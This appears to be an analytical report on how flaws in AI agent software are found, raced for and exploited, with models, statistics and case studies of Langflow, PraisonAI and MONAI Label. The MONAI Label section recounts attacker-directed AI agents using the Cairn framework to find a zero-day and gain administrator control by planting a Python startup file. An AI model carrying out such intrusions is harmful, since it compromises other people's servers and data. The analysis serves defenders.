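These methods work best if the code stays the same, people search at a steady or smoothly changing pace, and everyone agrees on what kinds of flaw to look for. OpenClaw meets none of these conditions.

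The program's code changes hundreds of times a day. Suwansathit and colleagues note that 150 advisories arrived in late February while the maintainers were still merging fixes for the previous 73. Versions of a program also share code, so one discovery can lead to another. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* points out that most models leave this out and treat each discovery in a single release as independent.

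A simple model shows why new code matters. Let $F$ be the number of undiscovered flaws, $g$ the number that programmers add each month, and $h$ the monthly rate at which searchers find each existing flaw. Then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = g - hF,$$

and $F$ settles at $g/h$, however many flaws the program had at the start. If programmers add 20 flaws a month and $h$ is 0.1, the program ends up with 200 undiscovered flaws. Searchers find 20 a month indefinitely, so the supply looks unlimited. Doubling the search rate would halve the number of undiscovered flaws to 100, but the monthly count would eventually return to 20.

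The pace of searching varies. OpenClaw's advisories nearly tripled within weeks as the program became famous. A new language model can also make many searchers better at finding flaws on the day of its release, which a curve fitted to earlier reports can't predict.

The kinds of flaw people look for have changed too. Three of the ten attack surfaces in Suwansathit and colleagues' map had no advisories in February but had some by April. Prompt injection makes the number of remaining flaws even harder to estimate because an attacker can reword one attack endlessly. The total depends on whether the maintainers' policy counts 50 wordings as 50 flaws, one flaw or none.

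An estimate of how many flaws remain could still work for a small part of an agent. A team could take a component that nobody has changed for a year, choose one kind of flaw, have several people search for it separately, and count the flaws that more than one person found. The team could infer little from the result about a component added last week.

### Whether finding flaws uses up the supply

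In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether looking for flaws makes software safer. He noted that publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, and some will attack owners who haven't updated their software. Publishing is worth this risk if attackers would soon have found the flaw anyway, or if each discovery leaves noticeably fewer flaws to find. Rescorla found no clear sign that the rate of discovery fell as programs aged.

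*Time Lag-Based Modelling for Software Vulnerability Exploitation Process* reports that Rescorla's trend lines fitted a version of Red Hat Linux but not Windows NT 4, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD. The supply of flaws in those three may still have been shrinking, because a slow decline would be hard to see in only a few dozen irregular reports.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter answered a year later with *Milk or Wine* (2006), a study of whether software goes bad or improves with age. They examined 15 versions of the operating system OpenBSD over seven and a half years and traced each reported flaw to the version that introduced it. This let them separate flaws in the oldest code from those added later.

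Flaws present since the start of the study made up 62% of the total. The rate at which people reported them fell slowly, but the decline was statistically significant. The median time before someone reported one was at least 2.6 years.

*Milk or Wine* is the better evidence on depletion because it separates old flaws from new ones, which could otherwise hide a decline among the old. But Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching, so reduced effort may explain some of the decline. OpenBSD is also unusual because its developers regularly audit their own code. OpenClaw is only about a year old and changes much faster. Searchers could be running out of flaws to find in its January code while newer code keeps the program as a whole from getting safer.

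Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, doubts that the supply of undiscovered flaws is limited. He contrasts his view with those of the security writers Dan Geer, who considered flaws scarce enough for someone to buy up the whole market in them, and Bruce Schneier, who thinks they are plentiful but that removing the easy ones helps a lot. Spring relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behavior, such as never revealing a password. Therefore, no tool can find every flaw in every program.

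The theorem doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited number of flaws. Programmers have proved that some small programs lack certain kinds of flaw. Removing the easy flaws also still makes an attacker's work harder. Spring advises distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand a successful attack. That is sensible for agent software even if the number of flaws is finite, because nobody can tell when they have all been found.

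### How often two parties find the same flaw

Rediscovery happens when a second party independently finds the same flaw. The more common it is, the more valuable a defender's fix is and the more dangerous any delay. If it is rare, most flaws that defenders fix are ones attackers would not have found for years. Two studies from 2017 measured how often it happens and got very different results.

A group that develops exploits gave Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND information on more than 200 flaws it had found, many of them still secret. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart checked which of these flaws other people had since made public. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection within a year, and less than 1% within 90 days. On average, a flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after its discovery.

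In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that at least two parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. For Android, the figure was 13.9% within 60 days.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the flaws studied. Exploit developers keep flaws that are valuable and hard to find, while a public bug tracker also contains easy ones that many people notice. RAND's figure leaves out second finders who kept quiet. A flaw known to both a criminal group and an intelligence agency could still be counted as never rediscovered. The true rediscovery rate for that collection must therefore be at least as high as the estimate.

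Herr and colleagues could count second finders only if they reported the flaw, usually before the fix came out, so their count also misses people who kept the flaw secret and people who would have found it after the fix. The four products are popular, and people can often earn rewards for finding flaws in them, so rediscovery may be much rarer in obscure software. Neither study observed attackers directly, and both predate language models that can search code.

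### Similar AI tools on both sides

A defender and an attacker who give the same model the same code may find different flaws, because the model's results vary from one run to the next. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), the security researcher Sean Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 model a section of Linux code containing a flaw he already knew about. The model found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. When Heelan supplied more of the surrounding code, it found that flaw in only 1 of 100 runs but also found a different one that was new to him.

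With an 8% chance of finding the flaw in each run, two people who each try once have a 0.6% chance of both finding it. If each makes 50 independent runs, the chance is 97%. Attackers and defenders with similar tools will therefore find more of the same flaws as both search more thoroughly. Current models are much stronger than o3, so they probably need fewer runs to find a flaw this hard to find.

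Overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find can help defenders. A maintainer who searches thoroughly before a release removes most of the flaws that an attacker with the same tool would find. The overlap hurts defenders if the attacker searches first, or if the maintainer finds the flaw and takes months to release a fix.

The direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of single cases. Ethiack and depthfirst both used AI to find CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw, but both were defenders. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) describes an exploit that criminals planned to use against many targets at once. The Next Web reports that the exploit relied on a mistake in the program's logic, not an error in how it handled memory or input. This case is evidence that attackers have capable tools, but not that defenders' tools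 would have found the same flaw.

The PHP2Shell case comes closer. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Security researchers reported two critical flaws in it after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and the fixes came out on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, writes that one of the company's honeypots recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public. The attacker may have found them independently, perhaps with a similar model. But word of the flaws also leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), so the attacker may have heard about them instead.

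Together these cases make a higher rate of rediscovery plausible, but they don't show what the rate is. Someone could estimate it by running several widely available AI tools on the same code, with the same budget, and comparing their confirmed findings. That would measure how much the tools' findings overlap, but not how often defenders and attackers choose to examine the same programs.

### The race as a calculation

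A small model shows how much a head start is worth. Suppose defenders find a particular flaw at an average rate of $d$ per year and attackers at a rate of $a$, with both rates constant and the two searches independent. The probability that attackers haven't found the flaw by time $t$ is $e^{-at}$. Adding up over every moment at which defenders might find it gives the probability that they are first:

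$$\int_0^\infty d\,e^{-dt}\,e^{-at}\,dt = \frac{d}{d+a}.$$

If the fix then takes a time $L$ to reach an owner's machine, attackers must also fail to find the flaw during that time. The probability that the owner is protected becomes

$$\frac{d}{d+a}\,e^{-aL}.$$

In the earlier notation, $L$ is $r + u$, the time to release the fix plus the time to install it. The formula leaves out $e$, the time an attacker needs to prepare and deliver an attack.

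If $d = 9$ and $a = 1$ per year, defenders search nine times as effectively as attackers and find any given flaw first 90% of the time. In a program with 50 independent flaws, attackers find five first on average, and the chance that defenders find all 50 first is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A 30-day delay raises the attackers' average from five to about 8.6, because they get another month to find each flaw.

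The table shows what happens when the rates or the delay change.

| Defender rate per year | Attacker rate per year | Delay | Flaws out of 50 that attackers find in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | None | 5.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 30 days | 8.6 |
| 18 | 1 | 30 days | 6.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 days | 5.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 days | 30.2 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 30 days | 0.6 |

With these numbers, doubling the defenders' rate of discovery helps less than cutting the delay from 30 days to three. The delay matters even more if AI makes both sides find flaws ten times faster. Defenders would still find 90% of the flaws first, but attackers would find about 30 of the 50 before the fix is in place. Defenders would have to cut the delay to three days to bring that number back down to 8.6.

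The result depends heavily on $a$, which nobody has measured for agent software. If second finders turn up at a constant rate, RAND's 5.7% a year corresponds to a rate of about 0.06 a year, as in the last row, and the 60-day figure for Android corresponds to about 0.9 a year. But these rates cover all second finders, most of whom were probably not criminals.

### What the model leaves out

Counting every flaw equally makes the defenders' position look worse than it is, because many flaws are not worth attacking. A flaw may expose nothing valuable, need an unusual configuration, or be harder to use than a stolen password. If only five of the 50 flaws are useful to attackers, defenders beat attackers to all five 59% of the time with no delay and 39% with a 30-day delay.

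Uneven attention has the opposite effect. Suppose 45 of the flaws are in well-known components, where $d = 10$ and $a = 0.5$. The other five are in a component that defenders neglect, where $d = 0.5$ and $a = 5$. The average rates are still close to 9 and 1, but attackers now reach 6.7 flaws first, and 4.5 of those are in the neglected component. Searching the well-known components more would barely change that.

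The searches may also not be independent, because attackers learn from published flaws and repairs. The rates change whenever a new AI model comes out, and programmers keep adding flaws to the 50. The mathematical model also leaves out the owner's other defences, such as a container, which could stop the attack.

An attacker may need only one useful flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. But to break into a particular organisation, an attacker needs a flaw in software that the organisation uses and the attacker can reach. The number of flaws attackers find first therefore doesn't measure how many break-ins succeed.

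### The attack on MONAI Label

In September 2026, an attacker's AI agents found and used a flaw in MONAI Label that no defender is known to have reported. MONAI Label is an open-source server program for annotating medical scans and training models to interpret them, and is not itself an agent. Amazon described the attack in a report on 20 November without naming the product. Reed (2026) points out in *SecBlog Weekly 013* that the name comes from the maintainers' own advisory.

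The attacker used Cairn, an open-source framework that coordinates several AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), Cairn's developers built it as a research and problem-solving tool for defenders. The attacker gave it the addresses of computers at universities in East Asia, outside mainland China, and told it to get shell access to them. The agents chose their own methods. The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours.

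Most of the hacking attempts failed. Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*, reports that one attempt on a university database involved 148 actions over 16 hours, including an attack using Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. In another attempt, on a university server with graphics processors, the agents collected about 80 real usernames from sources such as staff directories and academic papers. They tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords over six hours, and none worked.

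The agents listed the functions that the MONAI Label server offered and found one for uploading files. The server built each file's location from a name that the caller supplied, without checking that the location was inside the intended folder. A caller could therefore write a file elsewhere on the machine by choosing a suitable name, and the server required no login by default. The agents took about 11 minutes to get from listing the functions to writing files.

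The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that the agents gained full control of the server in a later session, not within 11 minutes, as some headlines suggested. The agents used the flaw to plant a file that the Python programming language loads whenever it starts. They then used one of the server's training features to start Python, which ran their file with full administrator rights. On a server where MONAI Label runs with fewer rights, the same steps would give an attacker less control.

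In another session, the operator gave the agents a connection into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon infers that the attacker had used the same flaw there but has not confirmed it. Greig's article states it as fact. Amazon links the attacker to China with moderate confidence, based on the prompts' language, the time zone and the choice of targets. It does not name a group or a government.

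Amazon is highly confident that this was a zero-day because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw. That rules out a published source, but somebody else may have known about the flaw privately. Even so, the agents would still have found it independently.

The newest release of MONAI Label, from 2024, contains the flaw, so defenders had about two years to find it. The flaw involves writing outside the permitted folder, which is close to one of the three types that Sun and colleagues' tool looks for in MCP servers, so a defender with similar tools could probably have found it quickly. The most likely reason nobody reported it is that few defenders were looking. In the race model, $d$ for this program was close to zero.

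The fix was slow to reach users. Amazon told the maintainers about the flaw, and they corrected the source code on 19 October, about 40 days after the attack. They published their advisory in the week of Amazon's report, but The Hacker News found on 21 November that there was still no release with the fix. Two days later, CISA added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited. US federal agencies had until 26 November to deal with it, according to Ana Maria Constantin's *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (2026). Without a new release, owners could turn on the login, block outside access or install the corrected source code.

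Amazon learned of all this because the operator had left Cairn's control panel open to the internet without a password. Amazon's analysts found the panel on 10 September and could read the instructions, the agents' output and the history of each attempt. An operator who set a password would have left much less evidence. Nothing in the public accounts shows whether either university had noticed anything.

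One exposed control panel can't show how often such attacks succeed, but it does record failures, which most reports of attacks leave out, as well as a success. Others have used Cairn too. Greig reports that Google saw it in break-ins at US aerospace companies, and that the security firm Gambit linked it to a criminal group attacking online shops.

### How long zero-day attacks go unnoticed

Amazon found the MONAI Label attack within about two days. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) suggests that zero-day attacks usually stay hidden much longer. It draws on records from the security company Symantec of files downloaded onto 11 million computers, including files that nobody recognised as malicious at the time.

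Once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified files that exploited it, Bilge and Dumitras could search the old records for those files. If a file had appeared before the flaw was published, someone had probably used it in a zero-day attack. They found such evidence for 18 flaws, and for 11 of them nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks went on for 19 days to 30 months before the flaws became public, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days.

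In their follow-up article, *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013), Bilge and Dumitras report that 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Defenders have few chances to notice an attack aimed at only a few targets.

Some of the attacks may have started before the records did, so these durations may be underestimates. The study also covers only flaws that eventually became public, and it can't include attacks that nobody linked to a flaw. It usually couldn't establish whether the attackers or the software's maker found a flaw first.

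Duplicates give a rough idea of how many attacks everyone missed. Symantec's analysts had separately identified 43 zero-day flaws for the same years, and about seven were also among the 18. If the two lists were independent samples of the same attacks, the total would be about $43 \times 18 / 7$, or 110, about twice the 54 on the combined lists. But 110 may be too high, because the file records could not reveal some kinds of attack, such as those that run through a web page, and this reduces the overlap.

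The study's method would miss many attacks on agents because it relies on finding malicious program files on Windows computers. Someone who exploits a missing check in a gateway, or hides instructions in an email, may never put such a file on the machine. To find these attacks later, an investigator would need old records of connections, model inputs and tool calls. If attacks on agents stay hidden as long as the ones Bilge and Dumitras found, an owner who deletes those records after six months would lose the records of how more than half of the attacks began.

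## From publication to attack and to installed fix

After an advisory is published, owners need to install the fix before attackers have an exploit ready. In the spring of 2026, researchers measured to the minute how long attackers took for flaws in two agent products, Langflow and PraisonAI.

### Langflow, hour by hour

CVE-2026-33017 was a flaw in Langflow, the agent-building tool that often runs as a service on the open internet. Langflow has a function that lets visitors build an owner's public workflows without logging in. The function also accepted workflow data from the visitor, including Python code, and ran that code on the server without isolating it, so an attacker could exploit the flaw with one web request.

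Most of the timeline below comes from *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), a report by the cloud security company Sysdig. The date of CISA's listing comes from SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* (2026).

| Time after the advisory | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The advisory appears on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026 |
| Within hours | Sysdig sets up honeypots running vulnerable copies of Langflow |
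| 20 hours | A scanner runs a test command on a honeypot |
| 20 hours 35 minutes | The same test has now come from four addresses |
| 21 to 24 hours | Someone with a custom script lists files and tries to install a second program |
| 24 hours 50 minutes | An attacker starts copying the server's environment variables |
| 8 days | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV list |

Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts. On a Langflow server, they usually include database passwords and the keys to cloud accounts and paid language models. Anyone who steals these keys can use them without returning to Langflow. The attacker also searched for databases and configuration files, and read the files that held the application's secrets.

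When the attacks began, Sysdig found no exploit code for the flaw on GitHub. The advisory named the vulnerable function and explained how a visitor's code reached it, which was enough to write an exploit. The test commands came from Nuclei, an open-source scanner that uses a separate template for each flaw. Nuclei's public collection had no template for this flaw, so someone had probably written a private one. The scanner's requests contained the CVE number, which is good evidence that the template's writer learned of the flaw from its publication.

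Only a few attackers seem to have been involved. Sysdig recorded six addresses in 48 hours. It describes the second address as a second attacker in its timeline, but says in the text that all four scanning addresses sent the same code and probably belonged to one operator. The two addresses with custom scripts sent stolen data to the same server, so one operator may have run both.

### What the honeypots could record

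Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy Langflow server, so nearly every request to one is a scan or an attack. Sysdig could also log each command. The 20-hour figure is therefore reliable for the first attempt on these particular machines.

It is less reliable as the time of the first attack on anyone. Sysdig set up the honeypots after the advisory came out, so they could not have recorded any earlier attacks. Attackers can also choose targets from services that scan the internet and list what they find. Those lists might not yet have included a server that went online that night, but they would have included Langflow servers that had been running for months. Attackers may therefore have reached real users' servers before Sysdig's honeypots.

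The honeypots also don't show how many real servers attackers broke into. They miss attackers who target a particular company and those who recognise a decoy and leave.

VulnCheck, which runs its own decoys, recorded attacks through two other Langflow flaws, CVE-2026-0769 and CVE-2026-5027. The attackers stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining programs and tried to move to other machines. Neither flaw was on CISA's list when VulnCheck published its half-year report.

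### PraisonAI and the meaning of "exploited"

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running several agents together. It has about 7,100 stars on GitHub, compared with Langflow's 145,000. One of its older server programs came with the login switched off, so anyone who could reach it could list the owner's agents or start their workflow.

This flaw (CVE-2026-44338) let a stranger run the job the owner had set up, but not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored the text of the stranger's message. Running the job thousands of times could leave the owner with a large bill from a model provider. If the job sent messages or changed files, it would do so on every run.

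Clark (2026) reports for Sysdig that the advisory for CVE-2026-44338 appeared at 13:56 UTC on 11 May. A scanner began sending general requests to one of Sysdig's decoys at 17:32 and requested the list of agents at 17:40, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory. The article's title describes the flaw as an authentication bypass and the case as part of a trend of rapid exploitation.

The request did use the flaw, since only the owner should be able to see that list. But the scanner never tried to start the workflow. Clark thinks it was checking whether the server was vulnerable so that someone could return later with other tools. That is plausible, but a research company mapping vulnerable servers might send the same request. The 3 hours and 44 minutes is therefore only the time to the first known probe, and there was no confirmed break-in.

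The scanner made two passes of about 70 requests, each lasting less than a minute. On the second pass, it tried addresses used by several kinds of agent software, including MCP servers. Its operator had probably added the new flaw to an existing list. That takes little work, which would explain why such a small project was scanned so quickly.

Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the catalogue. CISA does not count scanning for vulnerable machines. VulnCheck names PraisonAI among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, but does not say which flaw they used. A real attack could also have gone unnoticed. Clark points out that the server requires no login, so a stranger's request looks the same in its logs as the owner's.

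### How many flaws attackers use

VulnCheck's 495 newly exploited flaws include software of every kind. Their times to exploit vary enormously.

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 156 | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 56 | 11.3% |
| 2 to 4 years | 37 | 7.5% |
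| More than 4 years | 55 | 11.1% |

The median time from publication to evidence of attack was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. Over the same period, the share of flaws with evidence of attack on or before publication fell from 28.9% to 23.4%. VulnCheck concludes that attackers are generally getting faster, but the median also depends on how many old flaws are reported as attacked. If nobody had reported attacks on the 92 flaws more than two years old, the median would have been well below 80 days, even if no attacker had moved faster.

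AI products accounted for 28 of the 495 flaws, or almost 6%. VulnCheck's broad category includes OpenClaw and Langflow, but also Ollama, which runs language models on a person's own computer, and MLflow, which helps developers manage the models they build. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 10 of the 28 flaws.

Expel, a company that monitors other firms' security, tracks more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products. It reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the CVEs in ten tools, or 33 of about 775. Those 33 would be 2.6% of all 1,250. Some of them may never have been used in a real attack, because Expel counts demonstration code and predictions of future attacks as evidence.

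The 33 may also leave out flaws that attackers have used. Nine of the ten tools have exactly three flaws with evidence, and Langflow has six. This suggests that Expel selected the most worrying flaws for each tool rather than counting them all. Expel's six Langflow flaws include neither of the two that attackers used on VulnCheck's decoys.

### What is on CISA's list

Expel counted eleven AI-related entries on CISA's list up to 19 August 2026. Six were in Langflow and two were in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects programs to different companies' models. The other three were in MLflow, in Ray, which spreads computing work across many machines, and in Trivy, a security scanner in which someone had hidden malicious code.

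In early September, CISA added seven more flaws, including some in LiteLLM, the workflow tool Kestra and the web library Starlette, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA added the MONAI Label zero-day in November. Of these products, only Langflow is mainly for building agents. None of the CISA entries is an OpenClaw flaw, although VulnCheck's broader list includes at least one.

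Expel tracks 121 CVEs in Langflow and 102 in OpenClaw. If CISA had listed OpenClaw's flaws at the same rate as Langflow's, about five would be on its list. How people run the two programs may explain much of the difference in listings. Internet scanners can find a public Langflow server, and honeypots can imitate one. Most copies of OpenClaw accept only local connections, so honeypots are unlikely to record attacks on them.

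A flaw's absence from CISA's list is weak evidence that nobody has attacked it. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

### Why published times to exploit disagree

Sysdig and Clark both cite a project called the Zero Day Clock and present their cases as part of a collapse in time to exploit. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on AI and European product-security law, reports that the project's mean time to exploit fell from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in 2026.

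Other measurements give very different results. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, estimates a mean of minus seven days. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found a median of 298 days from public records collected by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

| Source | Time to exploit | Measured from | Measured to | Flaws included |
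|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 3 hours 44 minutes | Advisory | First probe of a decoy | PraisonAI's CVE-2026-44338 |
| Sysdig | 20 hours | Advisory | First attempt on a honeypot | Langflow's CVE-2026-33017 |
| Zero Day Clock | About 3 hours (mean) | Publication | First public exploit code | Flaws published in 2026 that have an exploit |
| VulnCheck | 80 days (median) | CVE publication | Earliest evidence of attack | 495 flaws newly listed as exploited |
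| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | 298 days (median) | Public disclosure | Earliest dated evidence of attack | 2,389 flaws with evidence after disclosure |
| Kutscher | −7 days (mean) | Release of a fix | First attack | Exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2025 data |

The Zero Day Clock measures when exploit code becomes public, which can happen long before or after an attack. In the Langflow case, attackers had a private exploit before Sysdig could find a public one. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their data feeds had recorded exploit publications as attacks, which affected 40% of the dates in their first measurement. When they corrected the error, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

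Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's figure of 298 days partly measures how long it takes to recognise and record an attack, because nearly two-thirds of their attack dates are the days on which a catalogue listed the flaw. Dating the Langflow attacks this way from CISA's list would give a time to exploit of eight days instead of 20 hours. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy removed dates on which a catalogue had added many old flaws at once, but they couldn't correct for ordinary delays.

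Mandiant's mean can be negative, at a week before the fix, even if attackers typically exploit a flaw after its fix. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the fix and a tenth flaw 160 days before it. The mean is minus seven days, but the median is plus ten. The mean can also fall when zero-days make up a larger share of the sample, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit flaws that already have a fix.

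Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that 97 of the 138 exploited flaws Mandiant studied from 2023 (70%) were zero-days. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records, only 59 of 366 flaws (16%) had their earliest evidence of attack before their earliest evidence of a fix. Late catalogue dates explain some of this gap. The samples also differ, because Mandiant draws on its investigations of serious break-ins, while public catalogues include many attacks by ordinary scanners.

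Grouping flaws by publication year, as the Zero Day Clock does, makes recent attacks look faster than they are. Suppose first attacks always came at an even rate over the four years after a flaw's publication. The median time to first attack for flaws published in January 2018 would be two years. For flaws published on 1 January 2026 and counted on 1 July that year, it would be three months, because the slower attacks would not have happened yet.

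This effect probably can't explain the whole decline. In a second dataset in *Certifying Ghosts*, the median fell from about 550 days for flaws published in 2019 to 2021 to between 3 and 11 days for those published in 2024 to 2026. The 2024 flaws had been public for at least 18 months, which left plenty of time for slow attacks to appear. Attackers have probably become faster, although better recording of early attacks could also have shortened the median.

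All these figures also leave out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked. Based on VulnCheck's numbers, about 35,000 CVEs were published in the first half of 2026, and 191 of its exploited flaws had evidence of attack within 31 days of publication. A flaw picked at random therefore had only about a 0.5% chance of a recorded attack in the first month. The chance was presumably much higher for a flaw like Langflow's, which anyone could exploit over the internet without a password.

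Some attacks never enter the data. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while companies often keep logs for only 90 days, so the records of how the break-in began were already gone. Counts of incidents involving agents are also incomplete. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) warns that its numbers reflect which companies and researchers publish reports, and that nobody should use them to estimate how often agents are attacked.

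### Whether AI discovery has led to more attacks

People are finding flaws much faster with AI, but the number known to be exploited has not risen nearly as fast, even though attackers can read the resulting advisories. VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more newly exploited flaws. The number attacked within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200.

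VulnCheck also compared its list with 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the report, considers this about the same as the general rate of 1.4% and calls AI-assisted discovery "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

However, the two rates measure different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited divided by the number of new CVEs, and 148 of those exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. The 1,061 AI-discovered flaws are mostly recent, if CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) correctly dates them to the first half of the year.

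A fairer comparison would use only recent exploited flaws. About 191 to 347 of the 495 could have come from that half-year, a general rate of 0.5% to 1%. Attackers may therefore have used AI-discovered flaws slightly more often than others. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate for those flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so the difference may be chance. It may also arise because AI searches concentrate on popular programs, which attackers prefer too.

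More attacks may come later. CyberScoop notes that the largest AI search programmes started in April and May, so many of their findings had been public for only a few weeks, if at all, by the end of June. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in July, up from 206 in June, and credited AI for the increase. Oracle fixed 1,449 that month, up from 309 in July 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). The July flaws came too late to affect VulnCheck's half-year count.

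VulnCheck reports that Anthropic announced 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its AI programme for finding security flaws, listed 1,611 in a public ledger and then stopped adding to it. Only 126 had become published CVEs, and attackers had used one. That is unremarkable, since about two of the 126 would be exploited at the general rate of 1.4%. Until the other findings get CVEs, a count of exploited CVEs will miss any that attackers use.

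Garrity treats the stalled ledger as a sign that Glasswing was overhyped. It could also mean that maintainers are still checking and fixing the findings, in which case many flaws could become public at once. The published counts do not show how many findings are real flaws that still need a fix.

Attackers' use of AI is even harder to count. The 1,061 flaws are those that someone publicly credited to an AI tool. Attackers don't credit their tools, so a flaw they found with AI would normally look like any other, though the MONAI Label zero-day was an exception.

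CISA's more recent numbers show a larger increase. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 flaws added to the agency's list in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. Expel's table of AI-related entries shows one added in 2025, five in the first half of 2026 and another five between 7 July and 19 August. The AI-related counts are small, and CISA may have changed what it pays attention to. They also don't show whether AI found the flaws.

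There is fairly good evidence that no flood of recorded attacks occurred in the first half of 2026, but it has little bearing on the much larger number of flaws that became public afterwards. Garrity expects advanced models to help defenders strengthen software more than they help attackers find flaws first. In support, The Next Web cites a recent Chrome update in which Google had found most of the flaws itself. But a vendor's early discovery of a flaw protects only owners who receive the fix in time.

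### What a fix tells attackers

A fix in public source code can reveal a flaw before owners can install a repaired release, as with CVE-2026-25253 in OpenClaw. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy describe another flaw that had been fixed in the source code but not yet in any release.

Clark writes that AI now lets attackers work out a flaw from its fix and build an exploit within minutes. That may be true for simple flaws, but neither of Sysdig's cases is evidence for it. The Langflow attackers had a detailed advisory and still took 20 hours to reach the honeypots, and the PraisonAI scanner needed only the address of an unprotected function.

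A vague advisory for an open-source program may delay defenders more than attackers, because a skilled attacker can usually recover the missing details from the code. Owners can use the name of the vulnerable function to block access to it, search old logs for attacks and judge whether the flaw affects their installation. The order of publication probably matters more than the amount of detail, since releasing the fix before the advisory gives attentive owners time to install it first.

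PraisonAI may have published its advisory before releasing a fixed package. Clark writes that the newest packaged release "at the time of publication" was still vulnerable, but that phrase may not refer to the advisory's publication.

### How long owners take

Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a fix at about 20 days. Suppose the fix is available when the advisory comes out and that owners install it at a constant rate with that median. The share who have installed it after $t$ days is then

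$$1-2^{-t/20}.$$

About 3% would have the fix after 20 hours, when the first attacker reached Sysdig's honeypots, and about 24% after eight days, when CISA listed the flaw. CISA now recommends installing fixes for the most dangerous flaws within three days, but by the formula only 10% would have the fix by then. The 20-day figure is a general one, and Sysdig suggests that data science teams, who run many Langflow servers, may not install updates on the same schedule as other departments.

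Nobody has a reliable count of agents that still need a fix. Li and colleagues cite estimates from late March 2026 that about 500,000 OpenClaw instances were reachable from the internet and more than 15,000 of those, or about 3%, were vulnerable to a known flaw that lets an attacker run commands. Securonix cited a much smaller count in which the share was 63%.

The percentages are hard to reconcile, but the numbers of vulnerable machines are closer. If the 63% applies to all 40,214 instances in the smaller count, about 25,000 were vulnerable. The scans may have differed mainly in what they counted as an exposed OpenClaw instance. Either way, thousands of owners had not fixed a known flaw on machines exposed to the internet.

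### Flaws that company scanners miss

Many companies rely on vulnerability scanners to find installed software with known flaws. Expel examined whether scanners from Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had a check for each of the 33 flaws it studied. On average, 60% of the possible checks existed. All three scanners had checks for every Langflow flaw in the study, but only four of the nine possible checks (44%) existed for OpenClaw's three flaws.

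Actual coverage may be better than Expel found. Expel looked only at Tenable's group of checks for AI software, although other Tenable products can also detect these flaws, and Qualys keeps most of its identifiers behind a customer login. Coverage could also be worse, because the study included only flaws with a CVE, which many of OpenClaw's advisories lack. An employee may also install an agent on a laptop without telling the security team, in which case nobody checks the agent.

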